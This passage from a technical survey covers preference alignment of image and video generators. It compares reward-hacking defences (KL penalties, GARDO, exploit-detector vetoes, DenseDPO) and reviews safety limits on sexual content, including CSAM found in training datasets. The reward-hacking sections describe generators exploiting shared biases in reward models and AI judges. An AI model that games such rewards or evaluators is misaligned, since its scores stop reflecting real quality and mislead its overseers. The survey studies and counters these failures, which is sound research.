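The standard defense is a KL penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with Flow-GRPO, the model scored 0.95 with or without the penalty. Without it, DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77, and the average ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to 0.44. With the penalty, DeQA fell only to 4.01 and ImageReward rose to 1.03. When PickScore was the reward, the penalty mainly preserved diversity. Without it, the pictures for a prompt became nearly identical.

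The drawback is slower training. *GARDO* compares several versions of the same experiment after 2,000 steps. It measures diversity as the average distance between the feature vectors of images generated for the same prompt.

| Training on GenEval | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
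| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The penalty preserved nearly all of the original diversity, but the GenEval score was 13 points lower than without it. Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 with a penalty by training for longer.

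An October 2026 paper, *iADD*, compares methods at equal reward and then at equal diversity, which is fairer than comparing them after the same number of steps. A KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but the paper's own method balanced reward and diversity better without a KL penalty. Independent tests would be useful because *iADD* is evaluating the method it proposes.

A penalty also protects the generator only as long as its reference model stays fixed. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* shows that DiffusionNFT already has a built-in pull toward the older copy that made its pictures. With that copy fixed, the ideal result is

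p*(x₀|c) ∝ p_old(x₀|c) · exp(2r(x₀, c)/b)

where b is the constant in DiffusionNFT's mixtures. But DiffusionNFT keeps updating the older copy, so the rounds compound as in repeated reward weighting, and the generator can drift far from where it started.

### Penalizing only suspicious pictures

*GARDO* starts from the observation that a penalty is needed only where the reward is wrong. To find such pictures, it compares the training reward with two other scorers, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each picture it computes

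U = (share of the batch it beats on the training reward) − (average share it beats on the other two scorers)

If a picture beats 95% of the batch on legible text but only 20% and 30% on the other two scorers, then U = 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, where 0.25 is the mean of 0.20 and 0.30. This large gap makes the high reward suspicious, so the KL penalty applies. Penalizing roughly the 10% of pictures with the highest U was enough.

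GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. This lets training continue but allows the same gradual drift as in DiffusionNFT. To protect diversity, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group. If two pictures each have an advantage of 1.4 and their distances are 0.3 and 0.1, the advantages become 0.42 and 0.14. Negative advantages stay the same, so bad pictures aren't rewarded for being unusual.

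The table shows that GARDO matched the GenEval score of training without a penalty and produced more diverse pictures than the original model. Another test used prompts for ten objects after training on prompts with one to nine. GARDO's accuracy was 38%, compared with 28% without any penalty and 9% with a strong one. So a strong penalty can also keep a generator from learning useful skills that the reference model lacks.

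The evidence on quality is weaker. The paper reports five "unseen" metrics, but its method uses two of them to choose which pictures to penalize. Of the other three, CLIP similarity rose, while PickScore and HPSv3 ended slightly below the original model's scores. GARDO greatly reduces the damage but does not eliminate it on HPSv3.

### Real pictures, pairwise rewards and early stopping

Another method, DDRL, adds training on real pictures. The survey of GRPO methods by Liu and colleagues gives DDRL's loss as the reinforcement-learning loss plus α · KL(p_data ‖ p_θ). This forward KL divergence equals a constant minus the average log-probability that the generator assigns to real pictures, so adding it resembles running ordinary pretraining alongside reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues did much the same in 2023 by mixing pretraining pictures into training.

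This penalty grows when the generator stops covering part of the real data, which the usual penalty can miss. It also pulls the generator toward whatever is in that data, so mediocre pictures there would limit the quality of its output. According to the survey, DDRL's tests used more than a million GPU-hours of training and 10,000 human evaluations, far more than for any other method here, but the survey does not report the size of the benefit.

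GRPO inflates tiny score differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. To address this, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) replaces scores with win rates, so a picture's reward is the share of the other pictures in its group that it beats. A judge can often rank two similar pictures correctly even when it cannot score either one reliably. But win rates don't remove a consistent bias. If a judge always ranks the slightly more saturated of two pictures higher, four almost identical pictures get rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Omitting the division by the standard deviation avoids the inflation with less computation, but in GARDO's experiment it raised diversity only from 15.6 to 15.9.

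Faulty clipping also contributes to reward hacking. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tracked the training reward together with a "gold" score that stands for true quality. Under Flow-GRPO, the gold score kept falling as the reward rose, but with corrected clipping it stayed stable at a similar reward.

Early stopping works only if the generator improves before it gets worse. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 [dev] on PickScore alone, it was already losing to the original model at the first checkpoint they evaluated. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty, unlike early stopping, lets the generator reach the full reward without losing quality.

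Other methods reward diversity directly. DiverseGRPO groups the pictures for a prompt by meaning and gives a bonus to those in small groups. According to the GRPO survey, this increased a standard diversity measure by 13% to 18% at equal quality. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) changes the training goal so that outputs appear in proportion to their reward. Two outputs with rewards of 3 and 1 would ideally appear 75% and 25% of the time, whereas pure reward maximization would produce only the better one. This made pictures more diverse, but the method trained a language model that rewrites prompts, not the image generator.

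### The Arena recipe

Averaging several rewards makes it harder to exploit any one of them, but the Janus-Pro study shows that simple combinations still leave flaws that the rewards share. Simple combinations can also slow learning. In GARDO's test, a reward weighted 80% for legible text, 10% for aesthetic score and 10% for ImageReward improved text much more slowly than GARDO did.

Ban and colleagues combine rewards more carefully. They trained FLUX.2 [dev], which has 32 billion parameters, with DiffusionNFT on 10,000 prompts from Arena's users. For each picture they compute the reward as follows:

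1. A preference model scores the picture. They tried both PickScore and their own model trained on Arena's votes.
2. A vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about whether the requested content is there, 18 per prompt on average. The faithfulness score is the share of "yes" answers. If the picture has no mandala, the question of whether the mandala is symmetrical counts as "no".
3. The same model answers questions about what should be absent, such as extra objects or a busy background. This constraint score counts only when the prompt calls for strict adherence.
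4. Each of the three scores is normalized by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that no score dominates because of its scale.
5. Detectors look for known exploits. If one finds an exploit, it cancels any positive preference score.

The total is

R = z_pref − v · max(z_pref, 0) + z_faith + g · z_constr

Here each z is a normalized score, v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, and g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for others. On a non-strict prompt, a picture with z_pref = 1.5 and z_faith = 0.2 normally gets 1.7. If it contains gibberish text, it gets only 0.2.

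A Gemini model decides in advance which prompts are strict, such as a request for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background", and which leave room for invention, such as "cat in red moccasins". About 31% of the training prompts were strict. Two of the researchers checked 400 prompts and agreed with Gemini's decision 89.5% of the time. Applying the constraints to every prompt reduced the win rate against the original model from 0.642 to 0.605, and some backgrounds became flat white.

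The researchers added the detectors after examining 205 failures of a generator trained without them. One detector looks for garbled or needlessly repeated text. The other applies only when the prompt asks for a style other than photography, and checks whether the picture looks more photographic than one from the original model. The detectors can only cancel points, so the generator earns no bonus for satisfying them. When the researchers instead added the detectors' outputs as another score, the win rate was 0.526, compared with 0.635 when the detectors could only cancel points.

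Finally, they averaged the weight changes from two runs, one with the veto and one without. The table shows win rates against the original FLUX.2 [dev] on 1,000 prompts. Where training used a preference score of that kind, the results shown are those with the Arena preference model.

| Training | Judge: Gemini-3.5-flash | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT's public recipe | 0.290 | 0.396 |
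| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| With constraints on strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| With constraints and veto | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| Average of the last two | 0.660 | 0.572 |

DiffusionNFT's public recipe uses the same algorithm with PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity, plus stages for GenEval and legible text. It produced much worse results than no training, so the choice of reward clearly matters. Preference and faithfulness rewards each did poorly alone, but together they beat the original model.

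With the veto, the generator won more comparisons for faithfulness and clean text but fewer for composition, and its overall win rate did not rise. One run clearly lost on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups, which helps explain why averaging the two runs worked. Averaging two checkpoints from the veto run gave only 0.644.

In blind votes by visitors to Arena's website, FLUX.2 [dev] rose from 1133 ± 14 to 1202 ± 13 Elo points. The 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. A version without the veto or averaging had already reached 1190, so the votes do not show that these last steps helped.

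The recipe also worked on a second generator, Ideogram 4, though the gain was smaller, from 1204 to 1224. Training damaged the text in that model's images, so the researchers had to add a reward for legible writing. Preference training alone gave a win rate of only 0.266 on this model.

As in the tests of the Arena preference model, each win rate comes from the best of five checkpoints in a single run. Gemini chose those checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts, which makes the win rates slightly too high. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the final model's win rate was 0.601. The detectors cover only known exploits, so a different reward or generator may need new detectors.

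### When the judge shares the flaw

Most of these results depend on automatic scores, which may share the training reward's mistakes. One can write the two scores as

training reward = q + b + e₁

evaluation score = q + b + e₂

where q is true quality, b is a bias that both scorers share, and e₁ and e₂ are their separate errors. If training raises e₁, the evaluation score does not rise and the problem is visible. If training raises b, both scores go up although the pictures are no better.

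Liu and colleagues suspect that PickScore overlaps in this way with their quality metrics, which stayed high when they trained on PickScore without a penalty. Adding more metrics helps little if they share the same weakness. On the 202 pairs with artifacts, HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA all performed at about chance or worse, so all three scores could rise while hands get worse.

AI judges have the same problem. In the Arena recipe, Gemini models filter the training prompts, write the checklists, decide which prompts are strict, expand the test prompts and judge the results. This makes the second judge, GPT-5.4, an important check. Both judges prefer the final model to the original, but they disagree about whether the Arena preference model or PickScore makes the better reward. The data therefore supports the full recipe much more strongly than it supports either preference model as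 the better reward.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary pictures is also weak evidence of its accuracy on the unusual ones that training may produce. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) therefore remeasured AI judges' agreement with people at each stage of training a language model that writes animation code. The judges agreed with people on 100% of the original model's outputs, 88.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 88.7% after reinforcement learning. Agreement did not fall further after reinforcement learning, which is good evidence against severe hacking of those judges. Image researchers could run the same check.

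Human votes are the strongest evidence, and they can contradict the metrics, as they did in Shen and colleagues' tests of SRPO. But the Arena votes are not entirely independent of the training, because the preference model learned from the preferences of earlier visitors to the same website. If those visitors favor attractive faces, for example, a generator that makes every face more attractive will gain votes.

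Even a perfect judge would miss a loss of diversity if it saw only one picture per prompt from each model. A generator that always produces the same excellent picture of a dog can win every comparison. Detecting the loss requires several pictures per prompt, each generated from different starting noise, and a measure of how much they differ.

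## Preference alignment for video

A video can be bad even when every frame looks fine. A runner's legs may swap places, a face may slowly turn into someone else's, or a glass may sink through the table. A video reward therefore has to cover motion, consistency over time and physical plausibility, which a single frame hardly shows. Newer models also generate sound, which has to fit both the prompt and the video.

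Physics is still difficult for video generators. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports ratings from 1 to 5 for clips that six models made from a starting image. The Seedance 2.0 model scored 3.73 for motion in sports scenes but only 2.87 for everyday physical reactions, and the other five models scored lower on both.

Labels and samples also take far more time and computing to produce. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators spent about 20 seconds on each five-second video, and that only 10.9% of the resulting pairs had a clear winner that was also a good video. With two videos per pair and one annotator per video, each useful pair took about six minutes of work. *Diffusion-APO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that aligning a video model in five stages takes 64,000 GPU-hours. That is about 67 times as many as Flow-GRPO's PickScore run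 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, though the models, GPUs and number of stages differ.

### Three scores for each clip

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) presents a large preference dataset from the VideoAlign project. The researchers used twelve generators to produce 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts. They then assembled 182,000 examples, each with a prompt and two videos from different generators. Annotators compared the two videos separately on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, and could declare a tie on any of them.

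The same annotators also rated each video from 1 to 5. Reward models trained on the comparisons were more accurate than those trained on the ratings, whatever the amount of data. People can often say which of two videos is better even when they would give both a 4.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, so Liu and colleagues used a version that does:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ · e^(r_B))

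Swapping A and B in the formula gives the probability that B wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With θ = 5, the value used in the paper, two videos with equal scores tie 67% of the time. If A scores 2 points higher, A wins 60% of the time, the videos tie 38% of the time, and B wins less than 3% of the time. A model trained without ties gave clearly different scores to the videos in many tied pairs, but when training included ties, the score differences for tied pairs stayed near zero.

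The reward model, VideoReward, is a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B that scores visual quality, motion and text alignment separately. Its input contains, in order, the video, a marker for visual quality, a marker for motion, the prompt, and a marker for text alignment. The model computes each score at its marker, using only the input up to that point, so the prompt cannot affect the scores for visual quality and motion.

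On a new test set of videos from recent generators, VideoReward chose the better video 73.6% of the time, excluding ties. VideoScore, an older model, scored 50.2%, no better than chance, but had scored 71.7% on two-second clips from earlier generators. Video reward models evidently go out of date quickly. In later tests by other groups, VideoReward's accuracy fell to 65.2% on clips from two open generators and 59.7% on pairs deliberately made to look alike. It also samples only two frames per second, so it can miss a flicker between them.

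### DPO with velocities

To adapt Diffusion-DPO to flow matching, one has to replace errors in the predicted noise with errors in the predicted velocity. Since the noise estimate is x_t + (1 − t)·v, an error in v changes it by (1 − t) times as much, and the squared error by (1 − t)². Substituting this gives

L = −log σ( −(β_t/2) · [ (e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref) ] ), with β_t = β·(1 − t)²

where each e is now a squared velocity error. At t = 0.1, β_t is 0.81β, but at t = 0.9 it is only 0.01β. The gap between winner and loser then has to be 81 times larger to lower the loss equally. Because β also controls how closely the model stays to the reference model, the derived formula allows the most drift at high noise, where the overall motion forms.

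Liu and colleagues compared this version with one that keeps β constant. They also tested fine-tuning on the winners and reward weighting with a weight of e^r. The table shows percentage win rates against the original generator, as judged by VideoReward, and total scores on VBench, an automatic benchmark of video quality and prompt-following.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | VBench |
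|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 |
| Winners only | 61.3 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 82.3 |
| Reward weighting | 59.1 | 69.7 | 48.4 | 82.3 |
| DPO, β_t = β·(1 − t)² | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 | 80.9 |
| DPO, constant β | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 83.4 |

The version with a changing β, which follows the derivation, does very well on two scores but sharply lowers the third, while a constant β improves all three. Liu and colleagues suspect that the changing β trains the noise levels unevenly, which matters because all noise levels share the same weights.

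VideoReward also labeled the training pairs, so the win rates mainly measure how well each method optimizes that reward. The independent VBench score rose by only 0.2 points. Human raters preferred the constant-β model to the original, but training it for too long damaged its videos.

The scores can conflict strongly in reward-guided sampling, which was tested with a separate reward model trained on noisy videos. Guidance by visual and motion quality alone won 86% of comparisons on visual quality and 93% on motion quality but only 27% on text alignment, much like the failed DPO run.

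### Why still clips win

Current video generators handle slow scenes well but tend to deform bodies in fast ones. Given a prompt for a dancer, one clip might show her almost motionless, while another shows her dancing with a badly bent arm. Many annotators will choose the first clip because her body isn't deformed, and DPO then teaches the generator to avoid motion. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) calls this motion bias.

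Automatic consistency metrics can hide a loss of motion, since a frozen picture is perfectly consistent from frame to frame. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on real videos of people, its subject consistency score rose from 0.933 to 0.937, while its score for the amount of motion fell from 0.521 to 0.469.

The answer in DenseDPO is to compare clips with the same motion. It takes a real video x and mixes it with two different draws of noise:

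x_A = (1 − η)·x + η·ε_A and x_B = (1 − η)·x + η·ε_B

The generator then denoises both. With η = 0.75 and 40 steps, it runs only the last 30, which also saves computation. The skipped steps would have determined the overall motion, so both clips keep the real video's motion and differ mainly in local details such as hands and textures.

Such similar pairs teach the generator less. With one label per clip, training on them preserved most of the motion but gave lower visual quality and text alignment than ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues therefore had annotators compare each pair second by second, which works because the same moment occurs in both clips. In more than 60% of pairs, each clip was better in at least one segment. A single label for such a pair also rewards the winner's bad seconds. The new loss adds up the segments inside the sigmoid:

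L = −log σ( −β · Σ_f l_f · [ d_f(A) − d_f(B) ] )

Here d_f is the trained model's squared error on segment f minus the reference model's, and l_f is +1 if clip A is better in that segment and −1 if clip B is. Tied segments are excluded.

The table shows scores from VisionReward, a video reward model, on 128 prompts with difficult motion.

| Training | Pairs | Text alignment | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
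|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| DPO, independent clips | 30,000 | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
| DPO, clips from one source | 30,000 | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| DenseDPO, human labels | 10,000 | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| DenseDPO, GPT o3 labels | 55,000 | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |

DenseDPO kept all of the original motion and otherwise matched ordinary DPO with a third as many labeled pairs. Human raters also found clearly more motion and no real difference in other respects. DenseDPO needed fewer videos, but labeling 10,000 pairs second by second took about as much annotation time as the baselines needed. The benefit comes from applying each label to the right second, since visual quality fell back to 0.342 when the researchers merged the segment labels into one majority label per clip.

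Short segments also make AI labels usable. Labels from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched people's on 70.0% of one-second segments but only 53.5% of whole five-second clips. Taking a majority vote over its segment labels raised agreement on whole clips to 70.6%, compared with 62.1% for VisionReward, which had trained on human preferences. The last row of the table shows that o3's segment labels work nearly as well as human ones, with 5.5 times as many pairs. A generator trained on VisionReward's own labels scored lower on all four measures, even with VisionReward as the judge, so the advantage of o3's labels doesn't come from matching the judge's preferences. One-second labels probably miss slower faults, such as a coat that gradually changes color.

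### Real videos as winners

Another way to reduce labeling is to pick the winner using automatic metrics. VideoDPO, an earlier method, combines several metrics into one score, but Du and colleagues say such scores work mainly for short clips. They instead use a real video as the winner and a clip generated from that video's caption and a reference frame as the loser.

The test used a 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Wan2.1 that animates a starting image. One copy was trained on 4,932 pairs of a real and a generated video, with the real one as the winner, and another on the same number of hand-labeled pairs. Evaluators rated the first copy's video quality better in 217 cases and worse in 95, with 183 ties. Training on the hand-labeled pairs lowered four of six automatic metrics below the original model's scores. Using real videos as winners also seems to counter the motion bias,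 as the amount of motion rose from 0.521 to 0.568.

However, plain DPO was unstable on a larger set of this kind. The errors on winners and losers rose together, the failure that the DPO loss permits, and the videos eventually dissolved into a grid-like blur. Du and colleagues stopped this by adding the ordinary flow-matching loss on the winner:

L_total = L_DPO + r · e_w, with r = β · (1 − σ(u))

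where u is the number inside DPO's sigmoid. This choice of r makes the pull toward the winner twice as strong as the push away from the loser. In the test on videos of people, evaluators preferred the result to plain DPO's on video quality in 262 cases and the reverse in 129.

### Updating the reward model too

As a generator improves, its remaining faults become subtler, and a fixed reward model may no longer detect them. *Dual-IPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore updates the two models in turn. The reward model starts from only 6,000 human-labeled pairs. It then labels new videos itself, reasoning through each comparison several times and taking a majority vote. A filter removes uncertain labels, and the reward model trains on the rest. The generator makes eight videos for each caption, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a DPO pair.

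Three rounds of training raised the VBench score of CogVideoX-2B, a small open generator, from 80.9 to 82.7. In a fourth round, the score fell to 82.3 with the old reward model and rose to 82.9 with an updated one. This supports updating the reward model between rounds, but the differences are small. The procedure also uses VBench to decide when to update the reward model, so VBench is not a fully independent test.

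On 1,000 test videos, the new reward model agreed with people 81.3% of the time, compared with 65.2% for VideoReward. This made little difference to the generators after one round of DPO, when the one trained with the new reward model scored 81.5 and the one trained with VideoReward scored 81.3. The method replaces human work with a lot of computing, as a round takes about two weeks on 128 GPUs, or roughly 43,000 GPU-hours if all of them run throughout.

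### Gradients from a frozen critic

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) uses a frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as a critic and needs no preference labels or trained reward model. For each captioned real video, a language model writes yes-or-no questions about text alignment, physics and visual quality. The critic prepares reference answers with short explanations, and the researchers keep only examples where every answer is "yes".

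During training, the generator makes a new clip from the caption, and the critic receives ten of its 49 frames. For physics and visual quality, it also receives ten frames of the real video. The loss measures how improbable the critic finds the reference answer, token by token:

L = −average of log p(y_k | video, question, y_1 … y_{k−1})

The gradient passes through the critic and the last few denoising steps into the generator. An explanation such as "the dog's paws touch the ground as it runs" gives the generator more specific feedback than a single score.

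On VBench-2.0, a harder successor to VBench, the original 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 scored 53.0. Training with VideoReward's gradient raised the score to 53.6 and Diffusion-DRF raised it to 55.4, while Flow-GRPO lowered it to 50.6. Diffusion-DRF reached only 53.3 when its critic gave yes-or-no answers without explanations, and 52.5 when the explanations were shuffled between questions, so the content of the explanations matters. Diffusion-DRF also raised the diversity score of the videos from 58.6 to 64.4, whereas training with PickScore, which was designed for single images, lowered it to 29.5.

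In a blind study of text alignment, participants preferred the new model in 29% of comparisons, the original in 17%, and neither in 54%. They did not compare the new model with the other methods. Training still collapsed after about 3,000 steps, and the best version took about 3.2 times as many GPU-hours as training with VideoReward. The gain disappeared without matching real videos.

DenseDPO, Du and colleagues' method and Diffusion-DRF all depend on real videos, which they use as the source, the winner and the reference, respectively. This reduces the need for preference labels but requires a well-chosen collection of captioned clips.

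### Training where the sampler goes

Diffusion-APO tries to get more out of each label. Standard DPO trains at random noise levels, but a sampler with 40 steps visits only 40 of them. Zhu and colleagues train near the levels that a sampler would visit. They start with evenly spaced noise levels σ and shift them upward:

σ′ = s·σ / (1 + (s − 1)·σ)

With s = 5, a noise level of 0.5 becomes 0.83. The method varies s between 3 and 6 and adds a small random offset. Each update combines five noise levels, four of them from the noisiest fifth of the range.

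The researchers fine-tuned Wan2.1 on 19,000 human-labeled pairs and measured the share of generated videos that were visibly distorted. It fell from 21% to 15% with standard DPO and to 8% with Diffusion-APO, for the same amount of computing. Without the random shift and offset, Diffusion-APO still reduced the share to 9%. The emphasis on noisy steps may therefore explain much of the gain, especially since Kang and colleagues found that a similar emphasis improved image generators. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this emphasis from that of combining several noise levels in one update.

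Zhu and colleagues' full pipeline ranks new videos with a vision-language model trained on human comparisons, although they present their method as a way to avoid reward models. On the newer Wan2.2, training with that ranker cut the distortion rate from 14.0% to 7.5%. A later stage with 50,000 human-labeled pairs cut it to 5.0%, so people still noticed faults that the ranker missed. Compressing the model to run three times faster raised the rate to 7.0%, and a final round of DPO lowered it to 4.5%.

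### Production models

*Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes how ByteDance aligned an earlier version of its video model. After supervised fine-tuning, ByteDance trained the model with three reward models. The first scores text alignment and stable shapes, the second scores the aesthetics of keyframes only, and the third rewards large, vivid motion and a lack of artifacts. Rewarding motion directly counteracts the advantage of still clips. Annotators chose the best and worst video on one quality, but only if the best was no worse on the others.

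ByteDance predicts the clean video during denoising and maximizes the combined rewards directly, much as ReFL does for images. It reports that this is more effective than DPO and GRPO but gives no figures. Diffusion-DRF's results on a much smaller model are consistent with this claim. ByteDance also alternates between updating the generator and the reward models, and uses the same method to train the separate network that raises the resolution. The published curves show all the rewards rising steadily, which would also happen under reward hacking.

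Human ratings are more informative, though they rarely isolate the effect of alignment. *RewardDance* (2025) reports that Seedance 1.0, aligned with the paper's reward model, scored 1.66 for matching the text, compared with 1.63 for Google's Veo 3.0 and 1.57 for Kling 2.1. The newer Seedance 2.0 led Arena's public text-to-video ranking in April 2026 by 79 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 61% of direct comparisons with the runner-up. Training data, model size and alignment could all have contributed to that lead.

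Sound adds another problem of assigning credit. A low score caused by garbled speech should not change the pictures. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), an October report on a model that generates video and sound together, therefore divides eight rewards into three branches. The audio branch covers sound quality, the match between sound and description, and whether a speech recognizer can identify the words. The synchronization branch, which affects both sound and picture, has three scores and a larger total weight than the audio branch (2.75 against 2.0). Reinforcement learning trains only 199 million parameters in the larger version of the model, 0.69% of the total.

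Some recent reward models also judge picture and sound together. *VA-Judger* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-Omni, which accepts both video and audio, first on easy pairs and then on hard ones. It then trains the model with GRPO on 9,136 hard pairs labeled by people. Half the reward is for making the right choice, and half is for the model's judgments on separate dimensions.

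## Sexual content

Image and video generators need limits on sexual content as well as good quality. Some sexual images are never acceptable, while others are acceptable depending on who asks and why. Developers have to distinguish four cases.

Sexual material involving minors, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), is always forbidden, whatever the user's age or purpose and whatever the artistic style. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes a ban on using the company's tools to sexualize children and a team that reports all the CSAM it finds.

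Sexual images of fictional adults are a policy choice, which can depend on the provider, the user's age and the country. (Sexual images of identifiable people also raise questions of consent and law.)

Refusing to generate legitimate nudity, as in medicine or art, is a mistake. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai et al., 2025) gives the example of a medical teacher who needs anatomically accurate images that a general filter might flag as explicit.

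A generator may sexualize someone when the user didn't ask for it. A user who asks for a woman eating pizza may get a woman in her underwear. A service that permits adult content might allow the same picture on request, so a filter that checks only whether a picture is allowed would miss the problem.

Rules for adult content can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) treats sexual images as violations but doesn't define when nudity in art or medicine becomes sexual. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* also listed sexual material as content to block in the Sora video app, and added limits on "mature output" for younger users, which suggests that adults could get somewhat more. Other developers can use OpenAI's free moderation model and set their own rules. The model takes text and images and returns a flag and a score for each category of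 harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

### How preference scores can add nudity

Optimizing for human preference can make a picture more sexual even when the prompt is harmless. *Bias at the End of the Score*, an April 2026 audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, measured this with ReNO, which optimizes only a picture's starting noise. The 504 possible prompts were of the form "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", and none asked for nudity. They combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations, though some left out the group, the situation or both.

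Three one-step generators made the pictures, and ReNO updated the noise 100 times. The researchers compared the pictures from before and after these updates in two ways. A classifier sorted them into four levels, from neutral to high, and anything above neutral counted as unsafe. A second program measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, not counting the face.

Using PickScore as the reward raised the share of unsafe pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women. PickScore had the strongest effect of the rewards tested, raising the unsafe share by 25 points with the generator PixArt-α. ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score produced a similar gap between women and men on one generator, SD-Turbo.

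The classifier counts even mildly suggestive pictures as unsafe, so a 19-point rise doesn't mean that 19 more pictures in 100 were pornographic. It may also react more strongly to women's bodies, which would exaggerate the gap, although the skin measurement, which doesn't use the classifier, shows the same pattern. Above all, the audit changed only the starting noise, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning on PickScore would change a generator.

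In principle, fine-tuning could have a large effect. Suppose a generator adds nudity to 1 in 1,000 pictures for a harmless prompt, and the reward model scores those pictures 0.5 higher than the rest. With β = 0.1, the exact solution of the common objective raises their share to about 13%.

### Abuse material in preference data

PickScore may have learned this tendency from its training data, the Pick-a-Pic collection. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) took ten random samples of 1,000 comparisons each and kept the picture the user preferred from each comparison. They labeled the contents of these pictures with an object detector and looked for labels that unexpectedly occurred together. Among the preferred pictures, they found CSAM, pornography, and sexualized images of women and girls.

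Pick-a-Pic's creators filtered the dataset with a list of forbidden words. Some of the remaining prompts still asked for sexual content, and a word list can't catch nudity that the generator adds by itself. For example, the prompt "Japanese redhead woman" produced an image of a naked person. After the researchers reported the rows they had flagged, the creators took the dataset offline.

The way the website collected votes may have made the problem worse. It showed two pictures and replaced one after the user chose between them. Users could otherwise move on only by changing the prompt, so some may have chosen a sexualized picture only because the other was worse.

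Wallace and colleagues also trained Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv3's training mix includes parts of it. The badly filtered dataset thus spread to other models, though its use doesn't show that either model learned from the abuse material.

### Why a safety limit is not a preference

Most alignment methods maximize an average reward, which can hide rare but severe failures. A generator that scores 1.30 on ordinary pictures but makes ten unacceptable ones per million, each scored −100, would still average about 1.299. It would rank above a generator that scores 1.29 and never makes an unacceptable picture, unless the penalty exceeded 1,000 points per unacceptable picture.

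A safety requirement is better stated as a limit:

maximize E[r(x, c)] subject to P(x is unacceptable) ≤ δ

For CSAM, the target for δ is zero, but no finite test can prove that a generator has reached it. If n tests produce no failures, they show only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take around 300,000 tests without a failure, far more than a preference benchmark with 1,000 prompts can provide.

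Disagreement between annotators also needs different handling for sexual content. If nine out of ten raters like an ordinary picture and one doesn't, a preference model can reasonably give it a high score. But if only one of ten raters notices that the person in a sexual picture looks like a child, following the majority is dangerous, and the picture needs expert review. Disagreement about adult nudity may just reflect different cultures and tastes.

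### Filtering the training data

As a first layer of protection, developers filter the pictures and captions they collect for training. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes safety classifiers meant to keep out explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. Companies also use hash matching, which turns each picture into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends combining hash matching with classifiers that can detect new abuse material.

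Without enough filtering, open training datasets can include child abuse images. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, an open dataset used to train generators such as Stable Diffusion contained hundreds of known abuse images. LAION, which had published the dataset, later removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. The removal helps future developers but doesn't change generators already trained on the old version.

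Even datasets for safety tools can contain child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 120 images of known or identified victims in NudeNet, a dataset of over 700,000 images that more than 250 academic works had cited or used. Several studies below measure nudity with a detector also called NudeNet.

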